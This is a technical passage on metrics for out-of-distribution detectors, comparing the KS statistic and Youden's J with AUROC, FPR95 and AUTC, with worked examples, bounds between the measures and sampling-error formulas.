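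Other papers report the detection error, which is (1 − D+)/2 when the threshold is the best one for the same test images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) describes choosing the threshold with the lowest error on a separate set of OOD images, or on misclassified ID images that stand in for OOD images. The error at a threshold chosen this way converts to J at that threshold, but D+ on the test images could be higher.

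There is a worse trap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers use "detection accuracy" or "detection error" for a value at a fixed TPR, such as 95%. With equal weighting, that accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{FPR95}) = 0.975 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR95}$$

which contains no more information than FPR95. It also depends on the positive class, as FPR95 does. The example detector has an accuracy of 0.80 at its best threshold, 0.75 at the FPR95 threshold with OOD as the positive class, and 0.70 at the one with ID as the positive class. Only the first can be converted to D+. The other two give a lower limit, because J at any one threshold can't exceed D+.

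### When the scores run backwards

Reversing the example's scores lowers the AUROC to 0.14. It also lowers D+ to 0, because the detector now flags ID inputs at least as often as OOD inputs at every threshold. D stays at 0.6 because the largest gap between the two ECDFs is unchanged and D does not depend on which one is higher.

A detector with a sign error therefore has the same D as the corrected version. Zhang and Du (2026) object to this in *Bounded AUKS*, a paper on finding defects in photographs of industrial products, and keep the sign of the gap. That seems right for evaluating a detector, since its users will flag high scores and not low ones. D is better if the question is only whether a score contains any information about which group an input came from.

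D+ also cannot distinguish a detector whose scores are reversed from one whose scores are random, because it is near 0 for both. Inácio and colleagues write that a Youden index (J) below 0 means that the rule for calling a test positive must be reversed. J can be negative at a single threshold, but D+, its maximum over all thresholds, cannot, because J is 0 when the detector flags everything or nothing. When D+ is near 0, a large D means the scores are reversed, and a D near 0 means they are uninformative.

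Reversed OOD scores have occurred in practice with generative models. A generative model learns a probability density over images, so an obvious OOD score is the negative logarithm of the density, or likelihood, that it assigns to an input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. The house numbers therefore received lower OOD scores than the CIFAR-10 images. The difference was almost identical in an ensemble of Glow models, which can compute an image's likelihood exactly, so it wasn't an accident of one training run. It also stayed roughly constant during training.

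The 2018 paper's explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because its pixel values have roughly the same mean but vary less. An invented case shows how this can reverse the scores. Suppose that each image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and that the numbers in ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In OOD images the mean is also 0, but the variance is only 0.25. The log-likelihood of an image x under the ID distribution is

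$$\log p_{id}(x) = c - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2$$

where c is a constant. The sum of squares averages 3,072 for ID images, with a standard deviation of about 78, and 768 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of about 20. Practically every OOD image has a higher likelihood than every ID image. If we use the negative log-likelihood as the OOD score, the AUROC and D+ are close to 0, while D is close to 1. A researcher who looked only at D would conclude that the detector was nearly perfect.

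The 2018 paper tested the explanation in two ways. First, making images greyer, which reduces the variance of their pixel values, raised their likelihood. Second, if the explanation was right, a model trained on ImageNet, whose images vary the most, would give higher likelihoods to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN than to ImageNet, and it did.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes that account. It finds the reversal mainly in models built from convolutional networks and coupling layers, such as Glow and PixelCNN. Some newer, more flexible models had the problem less severely, though it still appeared under certain conditions. The paper concludes that the cause is primarily a failure of optimisation. Better training may well help with real images, but it can't fully solve the problem, because the order is still reversed in the invented case, where the score uses the exact ID density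 and there is nothing left to optimise. The ideal score divides p_ood(x) by p_id(x), and a model of the ID data supplies only p_id(x).

According to *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023), SVHN's test images seem to come from a simpler distribution than its training images, which distorts likelihoods measured on them. This might have exaggerated the original result, but it doesn't explain why the ImageNet model also assigned higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

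### Where researchers report the statistic

OOD papers rarely report the KS statistic, at least under that name. In their 2023 review of the field's usual metrics, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues covered the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, error rates at a fixed TPR, and detection accuracy, but not the KS statistic.

Pohland and Tomlin are an exception. They report a KS distance beside the AUROC and FPR95 for twelve methods, including their own, PaRCE, which combines the classifier's confidence with how well a second network can reconstruct the image. They trained one classifier on images of an uninhabited lunar landscape and used images of an inhabited one as OOD data. PaRCE had a KS distance of 0.89 between correctly classified ID images and OOD images and an AUROC of 0.99, compared with a distance of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76 for the maximum softmax probability. On the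 speed-limit signs, where the OOD images showed a 20 km/h limit missing from the training data, both methods had a KS distance of 0.78.

Some of their other figures are harder to interpret. When separating correctly classified lunar images from misclassified ones, ODIN has a distance of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.40. If 0.02 were D, the ROC curve would stay within 0.02 of the diagonal, and the AUROC could not be lower than 0.48. The distance is probably one-sided, like D+, and ODIN's scores tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order. For misclassified against OOD images, the maximum softmax probability has a distance of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.76. A one-sided distance can't explain this, because a curve that never rises more than 0.13 above the diagonal can't have an area above 0.63. Those two figures presumably describe different groups of images. The same check works for any paper that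 reports both measures.

*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistic in a similar way to evaluate scores meant to be higher for a language model's hallucinated answers than for its correct ones. The researchers had a small model answer trivia questions and kept 2,500 hallucinated and 2,500 correct answers. Their method samples 20 more answers to each question, represents each answer's meaning as a vector, and computes the volume that the vectors span, which is larger when the answers disagree. For this method and four others, they compared the scores of the two groups with histograms and two-sample KS statistics. Two methods based on the model's word probabilities separated the groups poorly, with AUROCs of 0.639 and 0.655. The three that measure how much the sampled answers differ had AUROCs from 0.733 to 0.797, with semantic volume the highest.

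Since half of the answers were hallucinated, the detection-accuracy formula applies here too. Semantic volume classified 72.4% of the answers correctly, so J was about 0.45 at the chosen threshold and D+ was at least that. Semantic entropy, an earlier method that groups sampled answers by meaning, classified 63.8% correctly, so its D+ was at least 0.28.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses D as a supporting measure of separation. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations to push its answers towards some behaviour, and it works much better for some behaviours than for others. For each of 36 datasets, Braun projected activations from examples with and without the behaviour onto the steering direction, which gave two sets of scores, like a detector's ID and OOD scores. Steering was more reliable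 on datasets where the two sets were better separated. The main measure of separation was d′, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, which correlated significantly with both D and the AUROC across the datasets. D doesn't show which group scores higher, but this matters little here because the steering direction runs from the mean of the group without the behaviour to the mean of the group with it, so the group with the behaviour always has the higher mean score.

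The sign matters more in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), which rates metrics for judging whether a generated picture matches its prompt. The paper groups pictures by their errors, computes D between the metric's scores for neighbouring groups, and averages these values to get a separation score. A metric that consistently gave higher scores to pictures with more errors could still get a high separation score, so the order of the groups needs a separate check.

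Zhang and Du replace the maximum gap with an average. Several recent defect detectors have AUROCs of around 99% on standard datasets, so the AUROC barely distinguishes them. It also doesn't measure how much freedom a user has in choosing the threshold. Zhang and Du rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measure the area under J(t) over that range. This area equals the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score, which is 0.66 − 0.32 = 0.34 for the fifteen scores in the example. Their final metric averages J(t) over a narrower range of thresholds, which they set from the scores of defect-free images alone because users rarely have examples of every defect. This average is higher for a detector that works well across many plausible thresholds, whereas D+ depends only on the best threshold. However, the result depends on the scale of the scores. Taking the square root of every score in the example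 leaves D+ at 0.6, because the order of the inputs stays the same, but reduces the area from 0.34 to 0.27.

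## How the two measures are related and when they disagree

The AUROC and D+ both summarise J(t), the gap between TPR and FPR at threshold t. D+ is the maximum of J(t), and the AUROC is 1/2 plus its average, with each range of thresholds weighted by the share of scores that lie in it. One detector can have a higher maximum while another has a higher average, so the two measures can rank the detectors in opposite orders.

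### The average and the peak

Adeodato and Melo proved the identity by redrawing the ROC curve. They plot J against x, the share of all inputs (ID and OOD together) that the detector flags. This "KS curve" starts at 0, where the detector flags nothing, and returns to 0, where it flags everything. Its highest point is D+. If q is the share of inputs that are OOD, each point on the KS curve corresponds to a point on the ROC curve:

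$$\text{FPR} = x - qJ \qquad \text{TPR} = x + (1-q)J$$

With the threshold at 0.45, the example detector flags 6 of the 15 inputs, so x is 0.4. J is 0.6 and q is 1/3, which gives back the FPR of 0.2 and the TPR of 0.8. The equations turn the horizontal axis of the KS plot, where J is 0, into the diagonal of the ROC plot. They are linear and have a determinant of 1, so they change the shape of a region but not its area. The area under the KS curve is therefore the same as the area between the ROC curve and the diagonal:

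$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{area under the KS curve}$$

Because x runs from 0 to 1, this area is also the curve's average height. A perfect detector's KS curve is a triangle of height 1 with its tip at x = q. Changing the ratio of ID to OOD inputs moves the tip sideways, but the area stays at 1/2.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, writes the same result as a weighted average over thresholds and extends it to tied scores. The weight of the thresholds between two neighbouring scores is the rise in the pooled distribution from one score to the next, with inputs that tie at a score counting half below it and half above. In the example, most of these weights are 1/15. The thresholds on either side of 0.30, where three inputs tie, have weights of 2/15. Taking the values of J from the table of ECDFs in order, we get

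$$\frac{0.1+0.2+0.3+0.4+2(0.5)+2(0.5)+0.6+0.4+0.5+0.3+0.4+0.2}{15} = \frac{5.4}{15} = 0.36$$

and an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86, as before. (The weights add up to 14/15. The rest belongs to thresholds that flag everything or nothing, where J is 0.)

Baranovski proves that any mixture of the ID and OOD distributions gives the same average as the pooled distribution. In the example, we get 0.36 from the ID scores alone and also from the OOD scores alone.

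The average also has a more practical interpretation. If many users run the same detector and the shares of inputs they flag are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the AUROC minus 1/2 is the average J across those users. D+ is the J of the user who happened to pick the best threshold for this test.

Baranovski has an example in which the peaks tie. Two models each rank ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay. Here J is the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved:

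| Applicants approved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, first model | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| J, second model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both models have a D+ of 0.6, but their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.72. A lender with money for three loans would do better with the second model, whose top three applicants all repay. The first model gets its higher AUROC from the lower part of the ranking, where this lender approves nobody. D+ doesn't help the lender choose either, because it doesn't depend on where in the ranking the peak occurs.

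### How tightly one value limits the other

AUROC − 1/2 is the ROC curve's average height above the diagonal, and D+ is its maximum height above the diagonal, so the AUROC is at most 1/2 + D+. We can tighten this limit because the TPR can't exceed 1. For a given D+, the highest possible ROC curve starts at (0, D+), runs parallel to the diagonal until the TPR reaches 1, and stays there. The region above this curve is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − D+, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − D+)²/2.

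For the lower limit, suppose the curve is furthest above the diagonal at an FPR of x, where the TPR is x + D+. The curve never falls as the FPR increases, so everywhere to the right of x its height is at least x + D+. The area is then at least (1 − x)(x + D+). This product is smallest when x is at one end of its range, 0 or 1 − D+, and at both ends it equals D+. Together:

$$D^+ \le \text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-D^+)^2}{2}$$

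A detector can reach the lower limit if some OOD inputs score above every ID input and the rest score below every ID input. If 60% score above and 40% below, both D+ and the AUROC are 0.6.

Curves like that are unusual, and we can raise the lower limit if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This is the case when the likelihood ratio never decreases as the score rises, so a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of OOD. Sewak and Hothorn (2022), in *Transformation models for ROC analysis*, note that statisticians call such a curve "proper". A concave curve can't dip below the straight lines that join its best point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Those lines and the diagonal enclose a triangle with an area of D+/2, so

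$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{1+D^+}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the detection accuracy, so with a concave curve the AUROC is never lower than that.

Turning the inequalities round gives the range of D+ for a published AUROC:

| AUROC | Lowest possible D+ | Highest D+, concave curve | Highest D+, any curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.368 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.553 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
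| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Even if the ROC curve is concave, an AUROC of 0.95 is consistent with any D+ from 0.684 to 0.90, which corresponds to a detection accuracy from 84% to 95%. When D+ is 0.684, J stays at that value for all thresholds with an FPR between 0 and 0.316. When D+ is 0.90, J reaches that value at only one threshold and declines steadily from there. So for a fixed AUROC, a detector with a lower D+ is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

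An ROC curve drawn from a finite set of scores is a staircase and is rarely exactly concave, so the tighter limit is only approximate for real data. The example curve is not concave in several places, but its AUROC of 0.86 still lies between 0.80 and 0.92, the limits for a concave curve with a D+ of 0.6.

A published FPR95 gives another lower limit. At the FPR95 threshold, J is at least 0.95 − FPR95 if OOD is the positive class and at least (1 − FPR95) − 0.05 if ID is. These are equal, so either way

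$$D^+ \ge 0.95 - \text{FPR95}$$

This is one of the few calculations with FPR95 that doesn't require knowing which convention a paper used.

We can apply these limits to results reported without the KS statistic. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested eleven detectors on public ImageNet classifiers. One was Mahalanobis++, a version of the Mahalanobis detector that first scales every feature vector to unit length. With a ConvNeXtV2-B classifier and the 5,878 OOD images in the NINCO dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.9509 and an FPR95 of 25.35%. Lee and Kang define FPR95 as the share of OOD images that score at or below the 95th percentile of the ID scores, so ID is the positive class.

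D+ is at least 0.687 given the AUROC alone, and at least 0.697 given the FPR95 as well. It is at most 0.951, or 0.902 if the ROC curve is concave. The detection accuracy is therefore at least 84.8% and probably no more than 95.1%. To narrow this range, we have to assume something about the shape of the score distributions.

### The conversion for normal distributions

The usual assumption is that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let the ID scores have mean 0, the OOD scores mean d, and both a standard deviation of 1. The two densities cross halfway between the means, at d/2, and that is also where the gap between the distribution functions is greatest. If Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal, a share Φ(d/2) of ID scores and a share 1 − Φ(d/2) of OOD scores lie below the crossing point. Subtracting gives

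$$D^+ = 2\Phi(d/2) - 1$$

For the AUROC, take a random OOD score minus a random ID score. The difference has a normal distribution with mean d and variance 2, so the probability that it is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

| d | D+ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.921 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.983 | 0.088 |

FPR95 is the same for both choices of positive class here because the two distributions are mirror images of each other.

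Between d = 2 and d = 3, D+ rises by 0.18 and the AUROC by only 0.06. Equal increases in d produce smaller and smaller increases in AUROC as it approaches 1. Lee and Kang encountered this problem when they compared very accurate detectors, so for part of their analysis they converted each AUROC back to d, using d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

The conversion gives a d of 2.34 and a D+ of about 0.76 for the Mahalanobis++ result. We can partly check the assumption against the published FPR95 of 25.35%. Normal distributions with that d would have an FPR95 of 24.4%, which is close, so 0.76 seems a reasonable estimate for this detector.

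Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so the scores themselves don't have to be normally distributed. It is enough that some strictly increasing function would make both groups normal with equal spread. Sewak and Hothorn build their models on this idea and also give formulas for other shapes. At an AUROC of 0.921, D+ is 0.683 for normal distributions, 0.710 for logistic ones, and 0.727 for a model common in survival analysis, in which one group's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's. D+ varies much less across these three models than the limits for concave curves would allow. But in all three, the OOD distribution is a shifted copy of the ID distribution, possibly after a transformation, and this may not be true of real OOD scores.

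### Two detectors in opposite orders

If one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's at every FPR, its AUROC and D+ are also at least as high. The two measures can therefore rank a pair of detectors in strictly opposite orders only if the detectors' curves cross.

Suppose detector A gives 60% of OOD inputs a higher score than any ID input but can't distinguish the other 40% from ID inputs at all. Its ROC curve jumps from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) and then runs straight to (1, 1). The AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. The curve is furthest above the diagonal at the top of the jump, so D+ is 0.60.

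Detector B's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for in-distribution and OOD inputs, and d = 1.29. It recognises OOD inputs moderately well overall, but there is no subset of them that it recognises very well.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 | B |
| D+ | 0.60 | 0.48 | A |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.60 | 0.15 | A |
| FPR95, OOD positive | 0.875 | 0.64 | B |
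| FPR95, ID positive | 0.38 | 0.64 | A |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 0.21. A catches more OOD inputs below that rate, and B catches more above it. A clinic that can check only 1% of its ordinary photographs would catch four times as many unfamiliar images with A as with B. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, it would have to flag 87.5% of its ordinary photographs with A or 64% with B, and both rates seem too high to be usable.

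The two versions of FPR95 disagree about which detector is better because they depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve. With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 depends on the hardest OOD inputs, which A can't recognise. With ID as the positive class, it depends on how many OOD inputs the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs, and A does well there. Two research teams could therefore test the same two detectors on the same images, both report "FPR95", and recommend different detectors.

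D+ agrees with performance at a low FPR here, but it doesn't always. D+ is the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, at whatever FPR that occurs. For B, the FPR is 0.26. A detector could have a higher D+ than another because it performs better at an FPR of 0.3 or 0.4, and still catch fewer OOD inputs when false alarms have to be rare.

Lee and Kang tested a real pair of detectors that resembles A and B. They applied several scores to the outputs of DeiT3-B/16, a vision transformer, again with NINCO as the OOD data. These included the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, −ln Σ exp(z_k), where the z_k are the classifier's logits.

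| | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.807 | 0.745 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 0.359 | 0.417 |
| The same TPR if scores were normal | 0.337 | 0.238 |

The maximum softmax probability has a clearly higher AUROC, but the energy score detects more OOD images at an FPR of 5%. The last row gives the TPR at that FPR predicted from each AUROC by the equal-spread conversion. The prediction is close to the actual TPR for the maximum softmax probability, which in this respect behaves like B. For the energy score, the actual TPR is nearly twice the predicted one, so its curve must rise steeply at first and then flatten, like A's.

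We can't tell from these figures whether the energy score is also better by D+. They only show that D+ is at least 0.378 for the maximum softmax probability (from the AUROC) and at least 0.367 for the energy score (from FPR95). Anyone with the raw scores could compute D+ in seconds, which is a good reason to publish them.

### When the groups differ in spread

Both measures can miss a difference between two groups whose scores have the same centre. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while OOD scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This might happen if the OOD images all look alike and get nearly the same score, in the middle of the ID range.

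By symmetry, the AUROC is 0.5. J(t) is far from 0, though. The two densities cross at −0.216 and 0.216, and J has its extremes there:

| Threshold | OOD flagged | ID flagged | J(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.216 | 98.4% | 58.5% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.216 | 1.6% | 41.5% | −0.40 |

The positive and negative halves cancel in the average, so the AUROC can't detect the difference. D and D+ are both 0.40. The ROC curve isn't concave, because a concave curve with that D+ would have an AUROC of at least 0.70.

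Even 0.40 understates how different the groups are. About 96.9% of OOD scores and only 17.1% of ID scores lie between −0.216 and 0.216, a difference of 0.80. This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. It also equals half the area between the two density curves, or 1 minus the area that the densities share:

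$$TV = \max_{S}\,|P_{ID}(S) - P_{OOD}(S)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |f_{ID}(s) - f_{OOD}(s)|\,ds = 1 - \int \min[f_{ID}(s), f_{OOD}(s)]\,ds$$

D has a similar definition, but it uses only sets of the form "all scores up to t". It therefore never exceeds the total variation distance, and it can be much smaller.

Sewak and Hothorn state that the Youden index, which is the same as D+, equals 1 minus the overlap of the two densities, which is the total variation distance. They introduce this formula without conditions, but it does not hold for every pair of densities. The set of scores with the largest difference in probability between the two distributions contains every score at which one density is higher than the other. If the densities cross once, with the ID density higher on the left and the OOD density higher on the right, that set is everything below the crossing point, so a single threshold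 can separate it from the rest and D+ equals the total variation distance. If they cross twice, as in this example, the set is a band in the middle, which no single threshold can pick out. The formula does hold for the models that Sewak and Hothorn go on to use, where one distribution is a shifted copy of the other and the densities cross once.

Someone who knew that OOD scores cluster around 0 could replace each score s with −|s|, so that scores near 0 become the highest. D+ would rise from 0.40 to 0.80 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.94. But this requires knowing where the OOD scores will cluster, and scores from the next OOD source may cluster elsewhere. If a detector has an AUROC near 0.5 and a D well above 0, it is worth plotting histograms of the two groups before rejecting the detector.

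Total variation detects any difference between the groups, including differences that no threshold can exploit, which are of little use for flagging inputs. It is also hard to estimate from a finite list of scores. In the fifteen-score example, the only value that occurs in both groups is 0.30, which accounts for a fifth of each, so the total variation distance between the two lists is 0.8, compared with a D of 0.6. Without that tie, the distance would be 1, as it would be for two long lists of random numbers with no value in common. Unlike D, total variation requires a researcher to smooth the scores or sort them into bins to get a sensible estimate, and the estimate depends on how they do this.

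### The width of the gap

The AUROC and D+ both reach their maximum of 1 when every OOD input scores higher than every ID input. A detector that gives every ID input 0.05 and every OOD input 0.95 and one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 are therefore both perfect by either measure, though most people would rather set a threshold for the first.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that takes this into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the FPR and the false-negative rate (FNR, or 1 − TPR) against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves:

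$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right]$$

A lower AUTC is better. It is 0 if every ID input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, about 0.5 if the scores are random, and 1 if every ID input scores 1 and every OOD input scores 0. The two detectors above have AUTCs of 0.05 and 0.49.

The AUTC is yet another average of J. Baranovski proves a general rule for averages of this kind. Take any function w of the score that never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. The mean of w over OOD inputs minus its mean over ID inputs equals the average of J, with each threshold weighted by how much w rises there. If w is the score itself, all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally and the rule gives

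$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\text{mean OOD score} - \text{mean ID score})}{2}$$

The difference between the means is the area Zhang and Du start from. In the fifteen-score example it is 0.34, which gives an AUTC of 0.33. The AUROC weights thresholds by how many scores lie near them, so a wide empty gap between the groups counts no more than a narrow one. The AUTC weights them by distance along the score axis, so a wider gap improves it.

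Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a wide range of workable thresholds makes a detector safer in practice, where OOD inputs are likely to be more varied than in a test. They simulated nine detectors to show what the usual measures don't capture, and the detector with the worst AUTC had an AUROC above 0.95.

They also compared ODIN with SNGP, a network whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, and one set of OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet:

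| | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ID score | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Mean OOD score | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.264 |
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| OOD images missed at 5% FPR | 4.3% | 14.1% |

SNGP has the better AUTC because its mean scores for ID and OOD images are further apart. ODIN has the better AUROC, and at the threshold that flags 5% of ID images, it misses less than a third as many OOD images as SNGP. A user who sets the threshold from ID scores would be better off with ODIN on this test.

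Because the AUTC rewards width, it changes when someone rescales the scores, a limitation that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. The square-root transformation that shrank Zhang and Du's area raises the AUTC of the fifteen scores from 0.33 to 0.37. A function chosen to change the AUTC can have a much larger effect. If we stretch the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, where J is at its maximum, until it fills almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and squeeze the remaining scores into the ends, the average of J approaches 0.6 and the AUTC approaches 0.20.

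Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function can bring AUTC arbitrarily close to (1 − D+)/2, the detection error at the best threshold, but not below it, because the average of J can't exceed its peak. For the detector that scores ID inputs 0.49 and OOD inputs 0.51, this limit is 0, so the right rescaling would make its AUTC as low as that of the detector with the wide gap, or lower.

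AUTCs are hard to compare unless both detectors' scores are in the same meaningful unit, such as a calibrated probability of being OOD. Even then, the AUTC is best when scores are close to 0 and 1, while a calibrated probability for a borderline image might be 0.5. The AUTC also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which may not reflect how serious each error is. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend also reporting the areas under the FPR and FNR curves separately, along with the FPR and FNR at a fixed threshold chosen without the OOD test data.

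## Sampling error and comparing two detectors

An AUROC or a KS statistic computed from test scores is an estimate. If we tested the same detector on new photographs from the same two sources, we would get a slightly different value. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many tests of the same size. In large samples, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

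### The standard error of the AUROC

With 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, the AUROC averages a million pairs. They aren't a million independent observations, though, because each input belongs to 1,000 of them, and one OOD input with a very low score loses most of its pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil give a formula that allows for this. With A for the AUROC,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_{OOD}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{ID}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_{OOD}\,n_{ID}}}$$

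Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input. Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. Counting over the raw scores gives estimates of both. For the 109 CT scans, Hanley and McNeil estimated Q₁ as 0.818 and Q₂ as 0.831, which gave a standard error of 0.032 for the area of 0.893. The 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96.

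Readers who have only a published AUROC need an approximation. If the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions, the two probabilities depend on A alone:

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

GraphPad, the company behind the statistics program Prism, gives the same approximation for Q₂, although Prism itself uses a more complicated equation. For an AUROC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048 and Q₂ is 0.9256. With 1,000 inputs in each group,

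$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.0475 + 999(0.00226) + 999(0.02314)}{1{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

so the 95% interval is roughly 0.94 to 0.96. If the scores are normal with equal spread, both probabilities are 0.912 and the standard error is 0.0044, so the exponential formula is slightly pessimistic here.

The smaller group limits the precision. In the normal case, the standard error is 0.014 with 100 inputs in each group. With the same 100 OOD inputs, it can't fall below about 0.010, however many ID inputs we add.

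These formulas also assume that the inputs are independent. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025) warn in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data* that the pixels of a map showing where a species lives are not independent. Photographs of the same patient may not be independent either, so if 1,000 OOD photographs come from only 100 patients, the true sampling error may be closer to that of a test with 100 independent photographs.

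### The standard error of J

Suppose a researcher fixes the threshold before the test. J is then the difference between two independent proportions, F_ID and F_OOD, so their variances add:

$$SE(J) = \sqrt{\frac{F_{ID}(1-F_{ID})}{n_{ID}} + \frac{F_{OOD}(1-F_{OOD})}{n_{OOD}}}$$

If the scores in both groups are normal with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.95, F_ID is 0.878 and F_OOD is 0.122 at the best threshold, so J is 0.755. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error of J is about 0.015.

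We can't compare J's standard error directly with the AUROC's 0.005, because the two measures have different scales. Converting the AUROC to 2 × AUROC − 1 puts it on the same scale as J, from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one, and doubles its standard error to about 0.010. J is still noisier, because it uses only which side of the threshold each score falls on.

That comparison makes J look worse than it is, because J also rises more when the detector improves. If the distance d between the two normal distributions grows from 2.33 to 2.43, then 2 × AUROC − 1 rises by 0.014 and J rises by 0.020. In the normal case, these increases are 1.6 and 1.3 times their standard errors, so the AUROC is only slightly better at detecting the improvement.

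### Why the sample KS statistic is too high

The sample D+ is the largest value of J over all thresholds on the test data. At the truly best threshold, the sample J equals the true D+ on average. The sample D+ is at least as large as that J, so on average it overestimates the true D+. The same argument applies to D.

The bias is easiest to see with a worthless detector, one whose scores have the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs. Suppose we test it on 100 inputs of each kind and go through the 200 scores in order. J rises by 0.01 at each ID score and falls by 0.01 at each OOD score. These steps come in random order, and J ends at 0. D is the largest distance J reaches from 0 along the way, which is about 0.12 on average even though the true value of D is 0. The AUROC has no such bias, because it can fall above or below its true value of 0.5 and averages 0.5.

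The bias shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For a worthless detector whose scores don't tie:

| Inputs in each group | Average D | Average D+ | Average AUROC | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.5 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

The bias in D+ is smaller for good detectors because fewer thresholds come close to the maximum. In the normal case with an AUROC of 0.95 and 1,000 inputs in each group, the bias is less than 0.01. But a D+ from a small test set is still likely to look better than one from a large test set, which matters when comparing results from different papers.

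The remedy is to split the data, choosing the threshold that maximises J on one half and measuring J at that threshold on the other. The noise that made the threshold look good in the first half has no effect on the second, so a worthless detector's J averages 0 there. The result is an unbiased estimate of the threshold's true J. On average it is slightly lower than the true D+, because the chosen threshold usually isn't exactly the best one. Measuring J on only half the data also raises the standard error from 0.015 to 0.021 in the normal example. A researcher can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

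The threshold can be very uncertain even when D+ isn't. de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, show that the variance of an estimated cutoff depends on how sharply the two densities cross at that point. If J has a broad, flat top, many thresholds work about equally well, so the best one may change considerably from one sample to the next.

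### Confidence intervals for the gap

The usual interval, J plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. Sun, Li and Zhou (2024) replace it in *Biomarker combination based on the Youden index with and without gold standard*. They first add about four imaginary inputs to each group, half below the threshold and half above, which pulls J towards 0. They then compute the lower and upper limits from different variances, so the interval need not be symmetric.

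The fifteen invented scores give a J of 0.6 at a threshold of 0.45. The adjusted estimate is 0.39, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.60, so ten ID and five OOD inputs are too few to rule out that the detector is useless. With 1,000 inputs in each group, the adjustment would lower J only from 0.755 to 0.752.

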